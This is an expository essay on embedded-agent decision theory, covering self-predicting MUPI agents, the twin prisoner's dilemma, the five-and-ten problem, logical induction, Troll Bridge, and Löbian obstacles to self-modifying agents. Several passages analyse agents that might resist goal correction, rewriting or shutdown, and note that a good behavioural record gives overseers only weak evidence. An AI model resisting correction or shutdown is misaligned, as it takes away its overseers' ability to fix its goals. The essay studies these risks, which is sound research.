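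Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed a computable environment and a version of the simplicity prior for which the agent never converges to the best plan, even though it has a grain of truth. An agent that plans further ahead as time passes doesn't need the condition.

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but it keeps these predictions separate from its beliefs about everything else. It uses its actions to update only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts to update only its beliefs about its environment. So if it met an exact copy of itself, it would learn nothing from its own choice about what the copy would do.

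### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues, a team based mostly at Google, remove this separation in a framework they call embedded universal predictive intelligence, or MUPI. The agent's hypotheses are "universes". A universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent along with its surroundings. The agent's overall prediction $\rho$ is a weighted mixture of universes, and it updates the weights twice per turn, once for its action and once for the percept that follows:

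$$w(\lambda \mid ha) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}, \qquad w(\lambda \mid hae) = w(\lambda \mid ha)\,\frac{\lambda(e \mid ha)}{\rho(e \mid ha)}.$$

Joint AIXI uses the same rule, but MUPI's set of universes is large enough to include universes that contain the agent itself. One of MUPI's hypotheses therefore describes how the agent's actions come about, and the agent's predictions of both its actions and its percepts converge on the truth. To have this grain of truth, the agent's prior must include the true universe, which itself depends on the prior because changing the prior changes what the agent does.

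The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward when percepts are drawn from $\rho(e \mid ha)$. Meulemans and colleagues call this policy an embedded best response. The definition requires $\rho$ to give every action nonzero probability after every history, because $\rho(e \mid ha)$ is undefined if the agent is certain it won't take $a$.

They describe the result as an agent that acts as if its actions decide which universe it lives in. If the universes are deterministic, considering an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else. This changes what the agent expects the world to be like, not the world itself. The agent then takes the action for which the remaining universes have the highest average reward.

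### Evidence and causes in the twin prisoner's dilemma

Philosophers have long disputed whether this is a sensible way to choose. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself and cares only about its own payoff. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The agent's choice doesn't affect its copy, so the probability $q$ that the copy cooperates is the same either way. Cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $5q + (1-q) = 4q + 1$, so defecting is better for every value of $q$.

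Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good the news would be if the agent learned that it had taken them. Let $p$ be the probability that the other player's choice matches the agent's own. Cooperating is then worth $3p$, and defecting is worth $5(1-p) + p = 5 - 4p$. Cooperating is better when

$$3p > 5 - 4p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

An exact copy always matches the agent's choice, so the agent compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. It also cooperates if the copy matches with probability $p = 0.9$, because cooperating is then worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At $p = 0.6$ the values are 1.8 and 2.6, so the agent defects.

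A causal theorist will reply that the copy's move is already settled, and that defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the copy cooperates and 1 more if it defects. An evidential theorist will answer that an agent and its copy get 1 each if they both reason this way, but would get 3 each if both cooperated.

In MUPI, the two theories differ in a single step. A causal agent would update its beliefs about universes on its percepts but not on its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is right for an agent outside its world, whose choice is an intervention. For an agent inside, the choice is an event in the universe, so not updating on it discards information about similar agents. They also note that ordinary predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. The first argument shows that an agent's choice is evidence about its copies.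 It doesn't settle the dispute, because a causal theorist can accept this and still deny that evidence of a good outcome is a reason to choose an action.

The twins don't have to know that they are twins. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play the game repeatedly but care only about the current round. The payoffs are 2, 0, 3 and 1 in place of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Each agent starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise believes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Because they run the same program, they make the same move in every round, and each match is evidence that they are copies. With these payoffs, cooperation pays once an agent thinks a copy more likely than not. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, this happens when

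$$m_k < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

where $m_k$ is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect $k$ times in a row against a defector. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, both agents defect until $m_k$ falls below one ninth, then switch to cooperation in the same round and never go back. If the prior favours permanent defectors so heavily that $m_k$ never falls that far, they defect forever. Being copies is therefore not enough for cooperation, because the agents also need a suitable prior.

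An agent that leaves itself out of its model can learn to cooperate in the same way. Meulemans and colleagues give such an agent a probability $\alpha$ that it is in an environment where the other player's move copies its own. The agent learns to cooperate, although it wrongly believes that its choice causes the other's. They also show that when agents have to learn the rules as well, the two kinds of agent can settle into exactly the same patterns of behaviour. Self-prediction therefore isn't necessary for this sort of cooperation, but it gives the agent a correct account of why the moves match and a reason to expect matches before seeing any.

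### Why simple universes contain similar agents

That reason comes from the simplicity prior. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so it starts out with much more weight. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between an agent's policy $\pi$ and the rest of its universe $\nu$ by a quantity they call the degree of functional similarity:

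$$S(\lambda) = \log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

This quantity is zero if the prior treats the policy and its surroundings as independent, and positive if they are more probable together than by chance. If it is zero for every universe, a MUPI agent behaves exactly like one that leaves itself out of its model, so all of the new behaviour comes from the prior's dependence between policy and surroundings.

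In Solomonoff's prior, each extra bit of description halves a universe's weight. So $S$ is roughly $K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda)$ plus a constant, where $K$ is the length of the shortest description. In other words, $S$ is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the agent and its surroundings together. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, and an environment containing a copy of it takes 1,200. If a single 1,250-bit program generates both, the saving is 950 bits.

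Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior is always coupled, whatever programming language it uses to measure length, and that $S$ can be arbitrarily large. They build a policy and an environment from the same complicated function. Each needs a long description on its own, but a program for the whole universe has to contain the function only once. These pairs are contrived, so Meulemans and colleagues extend the result to agents and environments that share subroutines more generally, as long as the subroutines can be worked out from the behaviour of the whole.

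The theorem shows that some pairs are strongly linked, but it doesn't determine how closely a particular robot resembles a particular person or machine, which still depends on the programming language. A high $S$ also doesn't guarantee better predictions. On average over the universes in the agent's own prior, coupled beliefs predict at least as well as separate ones, but the two sometimes give identical predictions even when $S$ is very large.

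### An oracle for the agent's own predictions

All of this assumes a set of universes that includes the agent's own. A universe containing a MUPI agent must be able to compute the agent's predictions, which are averages over every universe in the set, including that one. Reflective oracles were developed to handle the same circularity, and Meulemans and colleagues show that they also work here. The team also offers an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

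A reflective oracle answers questions about any program, but the new oracle answers questions only about the mixture $\rho$. Given a history $h$, it says whether the probability that the next bit is $b$ is greater than $p$. Like a reflective oracle, it may randomise its answer only when the probability is exactly $p$. The mixture $\rho$ ranges over programs that can consult this oracle, so an agent that predicts with $\rho$ can be part of one of those programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every suitable prior has such an oracle, though it may have more than one.

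The inductor treats programs that run forever without producing output in a way that is closer to Solomonoff's original theory. A reflective oracle arbitrarily assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1, while the inductor leaves it out. However, the inductor requires all the agents to share one prior, and each program must fix a limit on its oracle calls before it produces each bit. This limit prevents unlimited planning, but an agent can still plan further and more accurately over time.

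Neither oracle is computable. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical version to lack a grain of truth, and they don't know whether this would make its predictions slightly worse or much worse. The agents must also all consult the same oracle, as in the earlier results.

### Where such agents end up

When MUPI agents play a repeated game with known payoffs, they approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. There, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for what actually happens. The result requires that the agents have a grain of truth and give every action a nonzero probability. A similar theorem covers agents that see different things and must learn what brings reward.

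Mutual cooperation between twins is an equilibrium of this kind, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each twin assigns probability $1-\varepsilon$ to both cooperating and $\varepsilon$ to both defecting. However small $\varepsilon$ is, an agent that considers defecting will conclude that its twin is defecting too, so it prefers to cooperate. Both cooperate, and neither sees anything that contradicts its beliefs.

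But suppose the agent instead assigns probability $\varepsilon$ to being the only one to defect. It would then expect a payoff of 5 from defecting, so cooperation would no longer be its best response. The two sets of beliefs make almost the same predictions about what will happen. They differ only about a move that a cooperating agent doesn't make, so the agent can't learn from experience which is right.

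A stricter standard, the embedded equilibrium, uses one distribution, known to all the agents, to evaluate moves they never make. The distribution is meant to reflect how the agents are related, for instance because they share genes or because a designer has made them play against themselves. Agents with identical mixtures come close to an embedded equilibrium in repeated games. However, the theory doesn't supply the distribution, so anyone applying the theory must already know what the agents' similarity implies about moves they never make.

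### Beliefs that experience never corrects

An agent's beliefs about actions it hasn't tried can also keep it following a bad policy, as the dogmatic prior does to AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents have to learn about their rewards, any deterministic policies in any environment form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. A robot that stands still forever could be in equilibrium if it believes that moving would be disastrous. In this setting, we therefore can't tell whether agents are doing well from the fact that they are in such an equilibrium.

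These beliefs can also arise from self-prediction. Like an ordinary agent, a MUPI agent can be dogmatic about what a new action would cause, but it can also be dogmatic about what taking the action would reveal. It might believe, for example, that agents like itself leave their routine only in universes where rewards are low. It would then treat leaving the routine as evidence that rewards are low, even if it thought the action itself was harmless. This is the same reasoning that lets twins cooperate, applied to a false belief. Because the agent never leaves its routine, it never finds out that the belief is false.

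A long record of good behaviour and accurate self-prediction would give overseers only weak evidence about what such an agent would do in new circumstances, because its beliefs about untried actions could be badly wrong without affecting the record. If a designer gave the agent a dogmatic belief that any harmful act would lead to disaster, that belief would protect people only until something persuaded the agent that it was false.

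Thompson sampling can break the trap by making the agent explore, but exploring carries the same risk of disaster as before. Nobody has yet adapted Thompson sampling to agents whose own actions count as evidence.

### An agent that might be rewritten

Meulemans and colleagues think their framework makes progress on two of the problems Demski and Garrabrant raised. Its world model includes the agent, and it replaces logical counterfactuals with the agent's uncertainty about its own policy. They single out another problem as still open: how an agent can safely change its own decision algorithm or goals while staying aligned with its earlier version's goals.

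Adding the agent to its own world model doesn't solve this. A universe can be any program, so the agent's hypotheses include universes in which someone rewrites it halfway through, and its predictions converge on the truth in those universes too. But the theorems about equilibria don't cover those universes, because they assume that the agent's own planning rule produces all its actions.

The planning rules also differ in how they treat a prediction that the agent will be rewritten. An agent that computes a full embedded best response ignores its predictions of its own actions when it plans, so it treats all its future actions as its own to choose, even if it expects someone to rewrite it tomorrow. A one-step planner relies on those predictions, so it can take the rewriting into account. But it evaluates the future by its current reward function, and if the rewritten version would earn less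 of that reward, the planner has a reason to prevent the change. That might help a good goal persist, but it would also give the agent a reason to resist people trying to correct a bad one.

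## Can an agent reason about choices it will not make?

MUPI requires an agent to give every action a nonzero probability, but an agent that knows its own code may become certain that it won't take a particular action. To work out what would happen if it did, it has to start from a premise it knows is false.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its universe as two short programs, $A$ and $U$, that can refer to each other's source code. The universe returns 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form

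$$[A = 5 \rightarrow U = x] \;\text{ and }\; [A = 10 \rightarrow U = y],$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

This looks safe, because the five is never worth more than the ten. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. Let $P$ be the statement with $x = 5$ and $y = 0$, so that its second half reads "if I take the ten, I get nothing". The agent's formal system can carry out the following argument:

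1. Suppose the system proves $P$.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof that ranks the five above the ten, so the agent takes the five.
3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
5. Therefore, if the system proves $P$, then $P$ is true.
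6. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove step 5 can also prove $P$.
7. The agent finds the proof of $P$ and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and the agent believes nothing false. Steps 1 to 3 only describe what the programs do, and Löb's theorem has been proved. The agent goes wrong because its design assumes, as step 4 shows, that a logical conditional describes what an action would bring about. When the agent doesn't take the ten, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars" are both true. The agent acts on the first, which is true because the agent acts on it.

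Demski and Garrabrant say they cheated slightly by making the ten the default. An agent that searches for any proof about its options, starting with the shortest, takes the ten in this simple universe. But in an equivalent universe that is harder to predict, the genuine proof is longer while the spurious one is about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

An agent that reasons with probabilities still has this problem. If it is certain it won't take the $10, it has to divide zero by zero to calculate its expected payoff from taking it. Adding a little doubt makes the calculation possible, but doesn't make the result sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would then be malfunctioning, so it may avoid the path on the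 right without having learned anything about the path itself.

People asked to imagine taking the five may also think something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind", but they still see that the ten is better. The agent lacks a sound account of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if a computation had an output other than its real one. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) presented logical counterfactuals as a promising direction for repairing the standard theories of choice.

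### Uncertainty about logic

One response is that a realistic agent won't know its own choice before making it, because it can't work out everything that follows from its code. But ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance.

Someone may be unsure what a computer will print because they don't know its input, and observation can settle that. They may also know the program and the input exactly but not have had time to work out the result. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, and only thinking can resolve it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of a program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is odd or even.

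The laws of probability require that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory assumes that reasoners already know every consequence of their beliefs. Applying the rule only after someone proves the implication doesn't help much, because it doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before then.

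### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement $\phi$ pays \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi) = 0.75$, corresponds to a probability of 75%. A slow "deductive process" outputs theorems, and $D_n$ is the set of theorems it has output by day $n$. Traders see the prices and buy or sell shares at them.

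Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the theorem appears in $D_n$, then gains 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is a theorem, ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents together cost \$5 and must be worth at least \$10.

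Let $T_i$ be a trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, and let $\mathbb{W}$ be an assignment of true or false to every statement. The trader exploits the market if the set of possible values of its holdings,

$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\},$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a finite amount and could gain an infinite one. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits, where "efficiently computable" means that the time needed to produce the strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. The older arguments for probability theory require that no bookmaker at all can exploit a reasoner. That standard is too strict, since a bookmaker needs only to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

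Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm has three parts:

- A market maker looks at one trader's strategy and finds prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing. It exists because of a fixed-point argument like the one behind reflective oracles. Imagine raising the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, within the limits of 0 and 1. Some set of prices stays put under this rule, and at those prices the trader buys only at \$1 and sells only at \$0. The algorithm searches for a close approximation that caps the trader's gain on day $n$ at $2^{-n}$ dollars, so its total gain stays below \$1.
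- A budgeter shrinks a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than a fixed sum.
- A trading firm combines all the efficient traders, each with several budgets, into one giant trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

The algorithm sets prices to counter the firm's trades, so no efficient trader can exploit them. The fixed point exists only because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, there would be no fixed point.

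### What a logical inductor learns, including about itself

In the limit, the prices satisfy the laws of probability. If the price of a statement swung up and down forever, for example, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. More usefully, prices can become accurate before proofs are found. If an efficient program lists theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ tends to 1, however long the proofs take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. When no efficient program can find a pattern in which statements are true, the prices converge to the frequency of true ones, so if remote digits of $\pi$ are unpredictable, "this digit is a 7" is priced at about 10%.

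A logical inductor also learns to predict its own prices accurately. For any efficiently described series of claims such as "today's price of $\phi_n$ is between 0.6 and 0.7", it learns to give the true ones probabilities near 1 and the false ones probabilities near 0, except when the price is very close to a boundary of the range. If the $n$th statement in a series is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents, those prices converge to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side they will fall on. This unpredictability at fine precision lets a logical inductor escape the liar paradox, which a reflective oracle escapes by randomising.

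Other theorems concern its future beliefs. Its price for a statement today approaches the price it expects to assign later, so it doesn't expect to change its mind in a predictable direction. Roughly, it also satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

If a logical inductor learned that it would later assign $\phi$ a probability above 95%, it would now assign $\phi$ at least about 95%. The exact theorem replaces "$> p$" with a gradual threshold, which lets the inductor distrust its later estimates for paradoxical statements. The theorem is about trust in later estimates and doesn't ensure that a later self will have the same goal.

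All of these guarantees are asymptotic. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time abysmal, and there is no computable bound on how long convergence takes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and does not usefully estimate how much computation a given task needs. Logical induction does show that a computable reasoner can have sensible beliefs about mathematics and itself, which earlier theories could not show.

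### Bets that never pay out

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report that an obvious way to build an agent from a logical inductor, taking whichever action has the highest expected utility at current prices, fails. They credit Garrabrant with the observation.

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day, and one trader starts with most of the money in the market. The trader bets that the agent will get five dollars if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten. The resulting prices lead the agent to take the five. The trader is right about the five, and the bet about the ten is called off because the agent doesn't take the ten. The trader therefore loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. The market still meets the logical induction criterion, because nobody can profit by correcting the price of a bet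 that never pays out.

One remedy is to make the agent take each action with a small probability $\varepsilon$, at moments it can't predict. Bets about the ten then pay out sometimes, and the agent learns the ten's real value. But exploration measures the effect of taking an action unpredictably, which may differ from the effect of choosing it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. Rare, random thefts might go unpunished, so exploration would teach the applicant that stealing is worthwhile, even though the interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant whose code made it steal on purpose.

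Garrabrant and colleagues say a good reasoner should give sensible answers to questions with impossible premises. For example, a mathematician can say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves, even though strictly anything follows from a falsehood. Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction's performance on such questions "interesting but unclear".

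### Troll Bridge

A decision problem by Sam Eisenstat shows how hard the difficulty is to remove. His *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* responds to Garrabrant's suggestion that proof lengths might identify the genuine consequences of a false statement. Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* retells the problem as a story. An agent gets a utility of 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for wading through the stream instead. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic.

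The agent uses the "chicken rule", a standard defence against the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. If it ever becomes certain that it won't take an action, it takes that action at once. A consistent agent can therefore never prove which action it will reject. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, which never happens if the agent's logic is consistent. So crossing is safe, but the agent can reason as follows:

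1. Suppose my logic proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. I would then expect −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so I could cross only through the chicken rule.
3. In that case, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would indeed lead to −10.
4. So if my logic proves that crossing leads to −10, it does. By Löb's theorem, my logic proves it.

The agent therefore refuses to cross. It would still refuse if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion and isn't weighing a small risk of inconsistency against a large reward. Experience may not help. According to Demski, an exploring agent built on a logical inductor can cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop forever once it finds the proof.

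One commenter on the essay thought the reasoning was sane, since an agent that crossed would have to be inconsistent and so had better not cross. Demski replies that a chess player must work out a move's consequences before judging it insane, and must do so without assuming that whoever makes the move has gone mad. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because they avoid it. This reply seems right for the probabilistic agent, which gives up a reward it could have had. The commenter's point is stronger for an agent that acts only on proofs. That agent can't prove its own logic consistent, so it has a good reason to stay off the bridge, although it is still wrong to be certain of the explosion.

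The example is contrived, and Demski says such trolls are not high on his list of concerns, but he uses it to test theories of counterfactuals. The chicken rule allows this proof, but dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common. He leaves open whether the answer is a full theory of logical counterfactuals or accepting that some problems are too hard.

### Judging actions by trying them

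Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question of what reward an agent would have received for an option it didn't choose. Their bounded rational inductive agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round $t$, it chooses an option, gives an estimate $\alpha_t$ of the reward, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define a reward for the options the agent rejects.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in every round and promises a reward $h_t$ for taking it. None of them has to describe the world, so the agent doesn't need a grain of truth. It must meet two conditions:

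- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have evidence against it. It must have followed the hypothesis's recommendation in some set of rounds $M$, and the hypothesis's record there, $\sum_{t \in M} (r_t - h_t)$, must fall without limit.

Suppose an agent that meets both conditions faces the five-and-ten problem in every round, with rewards of 0.5 and 1. One hypothesis always recommends the ten and predicts a reward of 1. This prediction is correct whenever the agent tests it, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and the agent can estimate less than 1 in only finitely many rounds. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it must earn 1 on average, which requires taking the ten in nearly every round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that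 if some easily identified option yields at least a known reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average.

The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the agent must choose between a sure payment and a bet that pays 1 if some distant binary digit of $\pi$ is 1. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to bet when the sure payment is below one half and to take the payment when it is above.

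A bounded rational inductive agent can also handle a choice that leads a logically omniscient agent to a contradiction. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that foresaw its own choice would always prefer whichever option it was not going to choose, which is a contradiction. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it.

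To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it predicts, up to its current wealth. The agent takes the highest bidder's recommended action, and that bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that overestimate their rewards lose wealth, but every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, such as $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so none is permanently excluded, while the total allowance per round shrinks to zero. Because the agent carries out the winning recommendation, every winning bid is tested against an actual reward, whereas a logical inductor's bets about untaken actions lapse. The agent must have more computing time than its hypotheses, but only slightly more.

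In the version of Troll Bridge where the bridge explodes only if arithmetic is inconsistent, crossing is always rewarded, so the theorem implies that this agent learns to cross in nearly every round. No proof can permanently outweigh a hypothesis if the agent keeps receiving the rewards it predicts. If the troll also blew up the bridge whenever the agent crossed as a test, the agent might learn to stay away, but it would do so because the bridge had actually exploded. Demski sees nothing wrong with ordinary trial-and-error learners staying away in this position, and compares it to avoiding a fire that burns you every time.

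Under this solution, the agent maximises only the reward of the current round and ignores how its choice affects later ones. Each test lowers a hypothesis's record by at most 1, so the agent must test a persistent false promise infinitely often, even if the recommended action is harmful. The theory also assumes that another round always follows, and it makes only loose predictions about groups of agents. Two such agents playing the prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate almost all the time, but the theory allows many other outcomes in which each does better than it could guarantee itself alone.

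### The right goal and the wrong choice

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes $5 instead of $10 even though its goal is sound. Its utility function is the number of dollars it receives, which is formally stated, refers to the right thing, and is programmed correctly and not tampered with. But a utility function only ranks outcomes, and the agent also needs a way to connect its possible actions to those outcomes. An agent that is unsure of its own utility function needs this too. Formally stating what a machine should pursue therefore includes specifying how it evaluates the actions it rejects.

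These mistakes are also hard to diagnose from outside. An observer who sees the agent take the five every day would naturally conclude that it prefers less money. If its designers then adjusted the utility function, they would be changing the part that already worked. Similarly, if a machine resisted shutdown because it spuriously believed that allowing shutdown would be catastrophic, its behaviour could look just like that of a machine with a bad goal.

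Bounded rational inductive agents correct such beliefs by acting against them and seeing what happens. This works when a decision recurs and the agent can survive and measure the results. It helps much less with a decision the agent can make only once, such as whether to disable its own off switch, where the agent has to judge the rejected option correctly without ever trying it.

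## Will an agent's successors keep its goal?

An agent that rewrites its own code, or builds another machine to continue its work, may be unable to undo a mistake once its successor takes over, so it has to judge the successor in advance.

AIXI never has to judge whether its successors will keep its goal, because the goal persists by assumption. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, instead follow Orseau and Ring in treating the agent as part of the world. Such an agent's future versions are ordinary parts of its environment, and it must be convinced that they will behave well and justify even the choice to leave its code unchanged.

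An agent has to judge whether its successor will keep its goal from how the successor chooses, because it can't work out the successor's every move. If it could, the successor would be no better at choosing than the agent is. A weak chess player can likewise be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to name the winning moves. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) makes this kind of judgment a requirement, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and researchers call reasoning that meets it Vingean reflection. In the paper, an agent "tiles" if it approves building agents much like itself, with the same goal, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

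### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proofs. Such agents run into a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a consistent formal system $T$ that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The theorem is:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

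The formula $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ expresses trust in $T$'s proofs of $\varphi$. $T$ proves this formula only for those $\varphi$ that it also proves.

The proof needs three facts about provability. If $T$ proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. $T$ can show that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is the conclusion. And $T$ can show that $\Box\varphi$ implies $\Box\Box\varphi$. The proof also needs a self-referential sentence $\psi$, equivalent to "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$", or $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$. Now suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Then $T$ also proves each of the following:

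1. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box(\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, because $\psi$ implies $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
2. $\Box\psi \rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$, by the fact about implications.
3. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$, because $\Box\psi$ implies $\Box\Box\psi$.
4. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$, from step 3 and the supposition.
5. $\psi$, because it is equivalent to step 4.
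6. $\Box\psi$, because $T$ has just proved $\psi$.
7. $\varphi$, from steps 4 and 6.

If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", then $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with a fallback policy, which might be to do nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component called the suggester. After an observation $o$, the suggester may propose an action $a$ together with a proof in $T$ that

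$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o, \text{fallback}),$$

where $EU$ is expected utility. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it follows the fallback policy.

Anyone who believes $T$'s theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. Suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a version with a better suggester and the same checker. It can prove from the new code that its successor will either act on a valid proof or follow the fallback. But to conclude that the successor's actions will be good, it also needs to prove that if $T$ proves an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this for all actions only if it can already prove that no action is worse than the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available. So the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly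 as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, shows that the restriction is awkward even when nobody rewrites anything. Suppose a machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in $T$, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine now knows that $T$ proves $A$, but it can't conclude $A$. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

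An agent can approve a successor with a weaker proof system. Let $T_0$ be standard set theory, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and build $T_2$ from $T_1$ in the same way. An agent using $T_7$ can trust a successor using $T_6$, which can trust one using $T_5$, but after seven rewrites the agents reach $T_0$ and have to stop. Extending the hierarchy to infinite levels doesn't help, because any series of steps down from an infinite level still ends after finitely many. Each rewrite also leaves the agent able to prove less, even if the rewrite was meant to improve it. For example, an agent that moves from $T_1$ to $T_0$ can no longer prove that $T_0$ is consistent.

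### The button that nobody presses

The obvious response, adding an axiom that lets the agent trust its successors, can make the agent put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the goal will be achieved either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

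In the formal version of this "procrastination paradox", pressing the button is the fallback, with a utility of 1, while waiting has the utility of whatever the same agent does next. An agent that trusts its successor's proofs can show that the successor will do at least as well as the fallback, so it concludes that waiting also has a utility of 1. Each version bases this conclusion on its trust in the next, so every version can reach it even if none ever presses the button.

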